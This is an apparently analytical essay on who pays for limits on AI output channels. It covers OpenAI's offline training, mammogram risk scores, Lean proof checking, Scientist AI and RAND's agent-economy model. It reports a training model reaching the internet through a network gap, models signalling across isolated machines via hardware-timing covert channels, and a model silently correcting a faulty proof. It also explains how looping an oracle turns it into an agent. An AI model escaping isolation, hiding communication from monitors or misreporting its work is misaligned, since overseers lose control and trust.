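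In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and extended its monitoring to more of its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers, so a training run with $100 million of monitored computing would need another $20 million. SiliconANGLE suggested that this extra cost could eventually raise OpenAI's prices for customers.

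The third pause was the broadest. On September 20, a model in training that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web reached the internet through a gap in OpenAI's network controls. OpenAI stopped that run and then all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Work resumed on October 1. OpenAI did not publish the cost, but if a new model would add $1 billion a month to revenue, releasing it 11 days later would cost about $370 million.

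OpenAI then removed live internet access from all training of its most advanced models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the models now search a stored copy of the web, much as ChatGPT does in Lockdown Mode. The rule will last until OpenAI has better safeguards. Full isolation is not yet possible because some tests need outside connections to run and to let people monitor them.

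Before relying on the new barriers, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models attack them, using hundreds of billions of tokens. At $5 per million, 300 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million, far less than one day of the delay in the example above. The models found real flaws, which OpenAI fixed or reported to the makers of the software. Some models signaled between isolated machines through the timing of shared hardware, a modern version of the covert channel Lampson described in 1973. OpenAI said the models found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about.

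日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the offline rule was still in force when OpenAI described its safeguards on November 18, and that OpenAI could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Anthropic had cut live internet access for its internal evaluations on October 9. The two companies narrowed their research channels within three weeks of each other, much as they had both connected their models to Zapier within about a week in 2023. Neither change removed internet access from the agents they were selling. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* justifies the difference by saying that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

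### Who pays and who would bear the loss

If a restriction costs a company money but protects others from a loss, the company has a financial reason to lift it as soon as that is safe, or even before. Restrictions should therefore last longer when the party that pays for them would also bear the loss. The cases so far are a rough test of this prediction.

| Restriction | Who gives something up | Who would bear most of the loss | How long it lasted |
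|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning text | OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI slightly | OpenAI | Since September 2024 |
| Lockdown Mode | The user | The user | Since February 2026, as an option |
| Approval of each step in Claude Code | The user | The user | About 13 months before Anthropic offered automatic approval |
| Caps on the length of GPT-3's text | OpenAI and its customers | The public | About two years at most |
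| No general sale of Mythos-class models | Anthropic and its customers | Owners and users of vulnerable software | About two months |
| Court order against Comet | Perplexity and its users | Amazon | Under five months |
| No live internet in OpenAI's frontier training | OpenAI | OpenAI and outsiders | Since October 2026 |

The restrictions that protected outsiders were mostly short-lived, as predicted. But Claude Code's approval prompts are a clear exception to the predicted pattern. Programmers would have suffered most of the damage from a bad command, yet many switched the prompts off or approved nearly everything in advance, because the prompts constantly interrupted their work and serious accidents were rare.

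Hidden reasoning doesn't quite fit the prediction either. Customers give up more than OpenAI does, but hiding the reasoning prevents a loss to OpenAI. The restriction has probably lasted because only OpenAI can lift it, and OpenAI gives up very little by keeping it and would suffer if rivals copied its models. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data have the same advantages. Amazon would also have lost little by excluding Comet, but it needed a court to enforce the restriction.

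So a restriction seems most likely to last when whoever can remove it would bear the loss and gives up little by keeping it. Seven cases are too few to establish this firmly, and the newest restrictions have had little time to fail. Companies also lifted some older restrictions after finding substitute protections, so early removal doesn't always mean that protection ended.

OpenAI's offline training will be a harder test because it is expensive and part of the benefit goes to outsiders such as Hugging Face. If a rival trains on the live web and produces better models, keeping training offline will cost OpenAI more every month, and the outsiders it protects will not share that cost.

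## Products that already sell narrow outputs

A company can keep a channel narrow without losing sales if its customers never wanted a wider one. Hospitals, drug companies and banks already buy scores, structures and forecasts, and mathematicians have begun to rely on a one-bit output from a computer to confirm that a proof is valid.

### A risk score for every mammogram

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the scans that need both of them. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial system that scores each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how radiologists used the score:

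1. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and scans that scored 10 went to two.
2. The radiologist saw the score before reading the scan. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologist looked at after a first reading without the marks.
3. Radiologists decided whom to call back for more tests. Their instructions were to call back the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

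Choosing one of ten scores takes 3.3 bits. Each mark adds about 17 bits if it can go in any of 1,000 places and has its own score from 1 to 98. The choice between one reader and two carries only about 0.4 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always "one".

That choice accounts for almost all of the work saved. In the interim results, which covered about 80,000 women, 36,815 of the 39,996 scans in the AI group needed only one reader. Radiologists did 36,886 (44%) fewer readings than in the other group. At 50 scans an hour, that would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

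The second reading could go because the score concentrated the cancers in a small group of scans.

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 1 in about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 1 in 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 1 in 14 |

The 7% of scans with the top score contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. Lång and colleagues also expected the score to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk scans and less likely to raise false alarms about the rest.

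The table can't show cancers that everyone missed, so the researchers followed the women for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. The data fit anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, which rules out a 20% increase, the most the researchers had been willing to accept.

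Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone. In the full trial, radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Of the 76 extra, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary treatment, and it was run at a single centre with mostly experienced radiologists. But a German study of 463,094 women, summarized in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, found a similar rise in detection, from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women.

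Doctors have not always gained more from open-ended answers than from narrow ones. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomized trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. The doctors had difficulty using its answers, whereas the Swedish radiologists had a fixed procedure for every score. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better one would not necessarily fix that difficulty.

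Sánchez also describes a system that checks the eyes of people with diabetes for retinal damage, without a specialist reviewing the result. In a trial of 900 people, it caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the damage. The result is close to a single bit, but a patient can go home based on it.

### What hospitals and patients pay

*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the Transpara licence at Linköping University Hospital in Sweden at €1.90 per examination and the cost of a radiologist's reading at €2.70. The hospital uses two readers only for scores of 8 and above, so about 70% of scans need one reading instead of two. This saves an average of €1.89 per scan, about what the licence costs. Under the trial's rule, with 92% of scans read once, the hospital would save €2.48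 per scan, or 58 cents after paying for the licence.

Lyth and colleagues estimate that AI would save €59,320 per 1,000 women over their lifetimes, because doctors would treat cancers at an earlier stage. They assume that AI finds the same cancers sooner and doesn't find extra, harmless ones, so the true saving could be smaller.

American patients often pay for the software themselves. RadNet, a chain of imaging centres, charges $40, roughly twenty times the Swedish price. Palmer (2026) reports in *Who will pay for AI in health care* that RadNet performs 1.6 million mammograms a year and that about half of the women pay the fee, which brings in about $30 million. RadNet says the program makes a profit.

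It is less clear that patients get good value. Andersen, Kunst and Richman modelled a different product in *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*. Their model was set in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each scan, so there is no second reading to save. They estimated that AI would add $936,430 to the lifetime costs of 1,000 women and give them about three more years of healthy life in total. That is roughly $303,000 per year of healthy life, three times the most they thought worth paying.

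US insurers have mostly refused to pay for software that finds cancers on scans. An adviser on billing codes explains in Radiology Business' *Radiology dominates FDA-cleared AI, but reimbursement lags far behind* that radiologists already receive a fee for this work, so a separate fee for the software would mean paying twice. Medicare does pay just over $1,000 when doctors use AI to analyse plaque in the heart's arteries, because it treats the analysis as a separate procedure. The price of a narrow output can therefore depend more on billing rules than on the information in it.

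### A proof checker as a gate

Lean is a programming language and theorem prover that can reduce a long proof to a one-bit verdict. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. The reader has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the wording of the statement, but not whoever wrote the proof.

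OpenAI used Lean this way in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. Smithsonian Magazine points out that in its simplest form this is a yes-or-no question. The official problem has four versions, so naming one takes two bits, and reporting whether the proof passed Lean's check takes one more. OpenAI proved the two versions in which the equations break down while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

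OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the work behind those few bits. About 10,000 agents working at once found the proof in 88 hours. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or nearly half a trillion bits at the rate for ordinary text. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

Lean checked the agents' proof but did not limit what they did while searching for it. They could run code and read a stored copy of the web, and OpenAI relied on monitoring and isolation to contain them. Those safeguards can fail even when the output is narrow. The internet breach that led OpenAI to pause its training came fifteen days after the agents finished, and a proof checker at the end of that run would have made no difference.

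OpenAI also published a long paper and the full Lean code, so the public received far more than a one-bit verdict. To receive only that bit, a customer would have to keep the paper and the code inside the sandbox. Mathematicians would have been unhappy with that, because they want to know why a theorem is true.

No customer paid for the proof. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. The prize for solving the problem is $1 million, and OpenAI said it did not intend to claim it. The result was worth more to OpenAI as evidence of what its next model could do.

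### What the gate leaves open

Lean can confirm only the statement it receives, and the statement may not mean what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so it evaluates 3 − 5 as 0. A bank that used natural numbers for account balances could produce a valid but worthless proof that no customer is ever overdrawn, because no balance could be negative whatever its software did.

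Readers of Computational Complexity discussed how a Lean proof might fail. One thought a badly encoded statement was more likely than a bug in Lean, since the known bugs seem to affect only examples built to exploit them. Another could imagine a large group of unsupervised agents finding and exploiting such a bug. This second worry resembles Sarma and Hay's warning about flaws in mathematical software, and it matters more as provers become more capable. A second, independently written checker would help, because a false proof would then have to pass both.

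Lean's acceptance of a formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof people read is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The model used the correct factors instead without saying so, and Lean accepted the result even though the original argument was wrong.

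Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. The researchers argue that the paper still needs ordinary human review, though they don't claim it is wrong and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They also show that, in general, no computer program can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical prose.

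A customer who wants only the verdict isn't harmed by a mismatch with the paper, but a mistake in the formal statement can ruin the product. An aircraft manufacturer therefore needs someone who can read its formal definition of "the control software never freezes". That definition may be one page long even if the proof is thousands. Sarma and Hay noted that writing a proof for a checker was often harder than the most rigorous pure mathematics, and one reader of Computational Complexity reported formal proofs about 1,000 times as long as the human ones. Models can now write these proofs, so the main remaining expense is deciding what to prove.

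### Protein structures, free and paid

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. A protein of 300 amino acids has about 2,400 atoms, not counting hydrogen. Specifying each atom's position to one part in 1,000 along each of three axes takes 30 bits, or 72,000 bits for the whole protein. That is about eight times the ceiling for a 500-token reply, although chemistry makes much of this information predictable. The output is narrow in its effects because the coordinates do nothing until a scientist uses them.

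Since 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have given away more than 200 million protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, which companies may use commercially. DeepMind said in November 2025 that more than 3 million researchers had used AlphaFold. Each prediction comes with a confidence score for every part of the protein, so researchers know which parts to check in the laboratory.

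Drug companies pay for potential drugs, and a structure is only an early step towards one. In January 2024 Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind, signed research contracts with Eli Lilly and Novartis for $82.5 million up front and up to about $2.9 billion more if the work succeeded. Less than 3% of the possible total was certain.

DeepMind also limited AlphaFold Server, a free service it opened in May 2024, in a way that protected this business. It barred commercial use and let researchers model proteins only with a short list of other molecules, so they could not enter a new drug candidate of their own. The restriction hardly changed the number of bits in each answer, but it excluded the questions that drug companies would pay most to ask.

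### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast given as a percentage needs only a few bits. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, grades such forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the best human forecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, and the institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Earlier that year, a system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth among hundreds of mostly human entrants in a Metaculus forecasting tournament.

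The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. It reported that the new model was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Governments pay for most of the centre's work, and airlines, farmers and power companies act on its forecasts.

Credit scoring, which is much older than modern AI, may be the largest market for a narrow forecast about individual people. A FICO score ranks American borrowers by how likely they are to repay, on a scale from 300 to 850, so it carries about 9 bits. FICO earned roughly $1.2 billion from scores in its 2025 financial year, mostly from lenders and others in the credit business who already had rules for using them.

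Unlike a weather forecast, a credit score can affect the outcome it predicts. Suppose a borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting at the normal interest rate. A poor score leads the bank to charge more, and the higher payments raise the chance to 13%. A model that predicted 13% would look accurate partly because its score had made the loan harder to repay. If the bank refuses the loan, nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

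The counterfactual oracle avoids this by learning only from answers that nobody reads. A lender could do something similar by approving a few applicants at random, regardless of their scores. If it approved 100 low-scoring applicants a year and lost $5,000 on each of 30 defaults, the experiment would cost up to $150,000 a year. A large bank might consider that a fair price for knowing whether its scores work.

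Hospitals can't as easily ignore warnings at random to check whether they are right. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may look false because doctors treated the patient in time. Sánchez cites an outside test of one sepsis model already in use. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model scored the first higher only 63% of the time, while guessing would do so 50% of the time. Routine use had not revealed the problem. The output was narrow and the question was well defined, but the hospitals had no easy way to check the answers.

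### How much of the market could work this way

The products that work well have a clearly defined question, an affordable way to check the answers, and an institution ready to act on them.

| Output | Bits, roughly | Who acts on it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram risk score | 3, plus about 17 per mark | Radiologists | Swedish hospitals; American patients |
| Verdict on a proof | 1 | Mathematicians and engineers | OpenAI, for Navier–Stokes |
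| Protein structure | Up to 72,000 | Biologists and drug companies | DeepMind for the free predictions; drug companies for research contracts |
| Credit score | 9 | Lenders | Mostly lenders |

Lean can easily check every proof as it arrives, but a hospital can't check every low score, so it relies on a trial that included 106,000 women and years of follow-up. After the trial, hospitals can use the software with little further checking. Strictly, though, the trial covers one version of the software on one type of machine, and a seller who updates the model may have to gather evidence again.

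An institution may also be ready to use an answer before anyone is willing to pay for it. By the end of September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized 1,357 medical devices that use AI, but Palmer reports that only three AI tools had the permanent billing codes that usually lead to insurance payments.

Most requests to a general-purpose model fail at least one of these tests. Nobody has measured the share that would pass, but the ChatGPT study allows a rough estimate. About half of the messages in it asked for information or advice. If a number or a choice from a list would satisfy one in five of those, and half of the people asking could easily check the answer and were ready to act, about 5% of all messages would pass. Anthropic and OpenAI together had run-rate revenue of about $105 billion at the end of July 2026, and 5% of that would be about $5 billion a year. If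 the one-in-five guess is off by a factor of two, the figure could be as low as $2.6 billion or as high as $10.5 billion.

Revenue does not have to depend on the number of messages, however. At $15 per million tokens, a one-token answer costs 0.0015 cents. Linköping's hospital pays €1.90, more than 100,000 times as much, for a score that carries less information than one token can. It pays this because it can safely build a procedure around the score. A company that wanted to support itself by selling narrow answers would also have to charge per decision, and in each new field someone would first have to pay for evidence that its answers are good enough to use.

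## Proposals for oracle-style deployment and who would pay

The narrow products on sale today each answer one kind of question. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants to build a general AI system that can answer any question but has no goals of its own. He calls it Scientist AI, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it. Other researchers would let AI act, but only under firm human control or on tasks with fixed limits. Anyone selling these systems would have to deal with customers who would rather buy an agent.

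### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data. An inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and outputs the probability of Y given X, averaged over the theories and weighted by their plausibility. A theory's plausibility depends on how well it predicts the data and how short it is, since each extra bit needed to state it halves its starting weight. A theory with ten extra bits of hidden instructions would start with 1/1,024 of the weight of the same theory without them.

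In their view, an AI system poses a serious risk of escaping human control only if it combines intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals. It could affect the world only through its answers, and it would start each question with no memory of earlier ones.

A rounded probability takes under 7 bits, but Bengio and colleagues also want users to be able to question the reasons for an answer in as much depth as they like. Scientist AI could therefore send as many bits as a chatbot. Unlike a low-bandwidth oracle, which is safe because of what it cannot send, it depends for its safety mostly on how its developers train it.

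*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the requirements for that training. Today's models first learn to imitate human text and then to give answers that people reward. Bengio's group worries that the first step teaches models human drives such as self-preservation, and that the second teaches them to please or steer their users. Scientist AI's developers would relabel the text. A web page that says the Earth is flat would become "someone wrote that the Earth is flat", with its source and date. Only items such as proofs, program outputs and direct measurements would enter as plain facts. The system would also have to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, as part of explaining why somebody made it. A user could then ask about the shape of the Earth and get more than a report of what people say.

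The other main requirement is consequence invariance. Developers may reward the system for explaining a fixed set of past data, but never for what happens after people read its predictions. They also must not choose between two finished versions by comparing how well each did after release. An oracle rewarded for future accuracy could gain by making the world easier to predict, and this rule removes that incentive. The rule also has a commercial drawback, because a company could not use its customers' reactions as a reward and could only add them to the data for a later training run.

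The central result of the 2026 paper is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards harm.

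Those numbers are only an illustration, and the theorem's value depends on the arguments that C and R are small. LawZero has proposed experiments to test those arguments. The paper specifies what relabelling text must achieve but does not give a finished method. Still, the mathematics is the main reason for Bengio's growing confidence. In January he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year.

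Gwern's claim that agents learn more because they can run experiments is also an objection to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues reply that a good predictor can estimate how much each experiment would reduce its uncertainty, and people can then run the best one. In the earlier toxic-dose example, the system would choose each of the ten doses, and a technician would test it. The laboratory would keep most of the saving but would have to wait for the technician ten times.

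### Turning answers into actions

A customer can turn a system that only answers into an agent with a short program:

1. A cheap model writes 32 possible next actions.
2. The program asks the oracle how likely each one is to achieve the customer's goal.
3. It carries out the action with the highest probability.
4. It adds the result to the next set of questions and starts again.

A job with 100 steps would take 3,200 questions. At 500 tokens per question and $5 per million tokens, the input would cost $8. The program would take 100 actions without anyone's approval, even though no answer would exceed 7 bits and the oracle would never act directly.

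Bengio and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2025 and noted that a user might create such an agent by accident. They proposed that another copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withhold any answer whose estimated risk of harm was too high. They added that technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties. The check works only while customers have to use the seller's service, since anyone with a copy of the weights could remove it.

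By the spring of 2026, Bengio was planning to build such an agent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he accepted that the world was demanding agents. After building the predictor, LawZero would use it to estimate which actions would achieve a user's goal and which would cause harm. The part that chooses actions could learn to find ones whose harm is underestimated by the part that estimates it. To prevent this, Bengio would train both parts as one network. He would also reject actions when the estimate of harm is too uncertain.

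Bengio said the same kind of mathematics could provide guarantees for the agent. But the theorem published in July covers only the predictor, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agents as a subject of current research. Until LawZero publishes an extension of the theorem to agents, buyers have much less reason to trust the agent than the predictor inside it.

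A company that sells answers by the question earns more from a customer who runs the oracle in a loop. This revenue makes the oracle easier to finance, but the loop defeats the purpose of building one. To prevent this, the company would have to monitor its customers for long runs of related questions, refuse to answer them, and give up the revenue.

### What Scientist AI would cost

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he did not expect Scientist AI to cost significantly more to train than an ordinary model. It could use the same kinds of networks and the same raw text, with a different training objective and a different way of presenting the data. He also expected it to reason better. But a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero first has to persuade someone to pay for it.

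LawZero plans two cheaper demonstrations. The first would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. The second would retrain a large existing model, which would be more useful to customers but would lose the mathematical guarantee. LawZero has already found that most of the openly available models it tried did worse on standard benchmarks after even a little retraining of any kind, probably because their makers had tuned them to those tests. This makes it hard to show that training for honesty leaves a model's abilities intact.

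Wiblin, the interviewer, said critics argue that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because the best models are advancing quickly and are so expensive to match. Bengio's answer is to release something useful early. The first product would be a guardrail that checks other companies' agents and blocks actions likely to cause harm.

Bengio agreed that a guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would roughly double the computing cost, though he thinks one that specializes in predicting harm could be smaller. OpenAI's estimate for its own monitoring was about 20%. Suppose an agent costs a business $30 a month to run and causes expected losses of $80 a month. A guardrail that doubled the running cost would pay for itself if it prevented more than $30 of those monthly losses. The business would then have a safer agent and more reason to use it, so Scientist AI may first earn money by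 helping to sell wider output channels.

### Tool AI and AI services

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, uses "tool AI" more broadly than Karnofsky did. He applies it to any system that people can control and use for a particular purpose, which could include a self-driving car. He wants governments to require companies to prove they can control a powerful system before releasing it, much as governments require trials of new drugs. He thinks controllable tools could bring most of the benefits people hope for from AI, in which case people would lose little by giving up the rest.

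Customers may value exactly what Tegmark would give up, such as an agent's freedom to work all night without asking. Tegmark replies that binding standards would apply to every company, so none would lose customers to a less careful rival. This addresses competition within a country that adopts the standards. For other countries, he argues that no government gains from building a system it cannot control.

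Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, gives a more exact definition in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would allow a system to be highly autonomous, highly general or highly intelligent, or any two of these, but not all three. He proposes limits on the computing used to train and run a model, and much stricter liability for systems that come close to combining all three properties.

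Aguirre's plan faces the same objection as Scientist AI. A company could sell a general and intelligent model that takes no actions, and a customer could make it autonomous by running it in a loop. Aguirre's proposal for joint liability partly answers this objection, because a victim could claim from the developer as well as the customer, which would give the developer a reason to prevent such loops. Joint liability would work less well if the customer had downloaded the model from a developer that no longer exists.

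In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed dividing work among a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might translate a contract, another might design a circuit, and some would develop new services. The services may take actions, so they are not all oracles, but none pursues open-ended goals in the world.

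Drexler saw this as an extension of how companies already develop software, so he did not expect it to require much sacrifice. Critics argue that a single agent would outperform separate services because it could carry what it learned from one task to the next. Drexler replies that customers who could already buy every service would gain little from an agent with goals of its own. Products in 2026 give each side some support. ChatGPT's directory of more than 1,000 plugins looks like a market for services, but OpenAI also sells an agent that chooses among them and works for hours.

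### RAND's two economies

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Tobias Sytsma's 2025 report for the research organization RAND, estimates what the whole economy would lose by keeping AI in an assisting role, which none of these proposals does. It compares two deliberately extreme futures: Tool World, where AI only assists people, and Agent World, where it can replace any worker or researcher and make copies of itself.

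In both worlds, output depends on capital, technology and labor. In Tool World, people supply all the labor, and their number follows US population projections, with growth slowing from 0.7% a year in 2025 to 0.5% in 2045. Agent World adds AI agents, each doing the work of one to ten people.

Technology improves as researchers produce ideas, which get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, AI also does research on its own, and each AI researcher is as productive as one to 20 human researchers.

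The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware society has built. Society spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on new hardware. The price of computing falls by 15% a year until it reaches a hundredth of its 2025 level. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, cheaper hardware also lets each unit support more agents, so the number of agents can grow faster than the amount of hardware.

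Sytsma chose values for the uncertain quantities at random 1,000 times and ran both worlds from 2025 to 2045 each time.

| | Average annual growth | Median annual growth | Average size in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster, with a median difference of 2.6 points, and ended about 3.6 times larger. A few runs with explosive growth account for much of that 3.6-fold gap. At the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2%, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.65 times larger after twenty years.

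Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of the runs, by about 0.1 points a year. In those runs the agents were inefficient and had little hardware. The results depended most on how many agents each unit of computing could support. Nobody knows what that number will be, and Sytsma's highest value for it is 1,000 times his lowest.

The gains also depended heavily on what share of researchers were agents. Growth barely improved where agents made up less than a quarter. Where they made up at least 90%, Sytsma puts Agent World's lead in annual growth by 2045 at over 15 percentage points in one passage and over 30 in another. If this pattern is right, a compromise that limited agents to a quarter of the research workforce would give up nearly all of the benefit.

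### What the RAND figures can support

Sytsma assumes that developers have solved alignment, so no agent in Agent World causes serious harm, and that displaced workers move smoothly into other jobs. He presents the result as an upper limit on the benefits of agents and separately calculates how large the benefits of safety would have to be to outweigh them. Through 2045, Tool World would have to offer advantages worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of current GDP. Extending the calculation past 2045 raises this to 2.4 to 7.7 years.

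Those sums are large, but so is the possible loss. If a catastrophe would cost the equivalent of 50 years of GDP, Tool World would have to lower the chance of one by 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points to be worth choosing, using the range through 2045. The growth figures don't measure how much risk agents add, and somebody who thinks they add a tenth of a percentage point would choose Agent World.

The extra 0.2 points of growth in Tool World also probably underestimates what assistive AI can do. Sytsma defines Tool World so that its growth is tied to the human population, and says its slower growth is therefore unsurprising. Its tools also raise output only by helping researchers find ideas, so software that let an accountant do twice as much work would add nothing directly, and neither would the mammogram scores that let one Swedish radiologist do the work of two.

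Sytsma's two worlds differ in whether AI can replace people, not in what AI is allowed to send. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did research without people, so they belong in Agent World. But they could have done the same work in a sandbox and released only a proof. An economy could let AI do most of its research this way while people put the results into practice. It would keep some of Agent World's growth with a much narrower output channel. Sytsma's results do not show how much growth it would keep, because he does not separate the gains from research and production.

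### Society's loss and one company's loss

A company can't work out how much it would lose by not selling AI agents from an estimate of what society would lose without them, even a perfect one. Suppose agents would add $1 trillion a year to the economy, and the five companies that sell them would together keep a tenth of that as profit, split equally at $20 billion each. If one company refuses to sell agents, it loses its $20 billion, but its customers go to the other four, so the economy loses almost nothing and becomes hardly any safer. If all five refuse, the economy loses $1 trillion.

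RAND's figures are for the case in which every company gives up agents. A donor who paid only one of the five companies $20 billion a year to give them up would get very little safety. A ban on agents at all five would require no money from the donor, but it would cost the companies' customers $900 billion a year.

Competition may also discourage leading companies from researching an alternative. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that a leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI would fall behind its main competitor if the idea failed, while a company already losing the race might find the gamble attractive. Bengio thought this plausible. He said the leading companies could afford the work but were too absorbed in short-term competition to give it much attention.

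### Who could close the gap

The shop that lets a model issue refunds instead of drafting them gains a net $20 a month, while other people lose an average of $420. Any scheme to make the shop choose the narrow version, which only drafts refunds, has to change a term in the buyer's condition, V > C + qL, or take the wide version, which issues them, off the market.

**Public and philanthropic funding.** A subsidy of just over $20 a month for the version that drafts refunds would be enough to get a shop to choose it, because the wider version would then cost that much more by comparison. For a million such shops, the subsidy would cost about $240 million a year and prevent about $5 billion of harm to other people. Few real subsidies would prevent so much harm for the money, since many customers gain far more than $20 a month from an agent and would need a larger subsidy to switch.

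Existing grants pay for research rather than deployment. LawZero started with nearly $30 million from donors including Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). SiliconANGLE reported that the money would support its 15 staff for about 18 months. The Gates Foundation added a grant in August 2025 (LawZero, 2025), and the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026 (LawZero, 2026).

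By the spring of 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy, roughly what Anthropic took in every four and a half hours in the third quarter. Bengio was negotiating with several governments and expected to have hundreds of millions soon. That money could pay for a convincing demonstration, but the demonstration would change a buyer's choice only if it led to a product good enough to reduce V, the agent's advantage over the narrow alternative.

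A government can order a narrow product for itself and pay the fixed costs of developing it, such as the trials a hospital would want to see. Other buyers could then get it for less. So far, the largest orders have tended to be for agents. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, partly to develop agents for military work.

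Governments, like companies, have trouble paying for human checks. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, which created pressure to give the drones more autonomy. A government order would also have to be very large to affect what a company sells to everyone else. Even $200 million spent in one year would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in July 2026.

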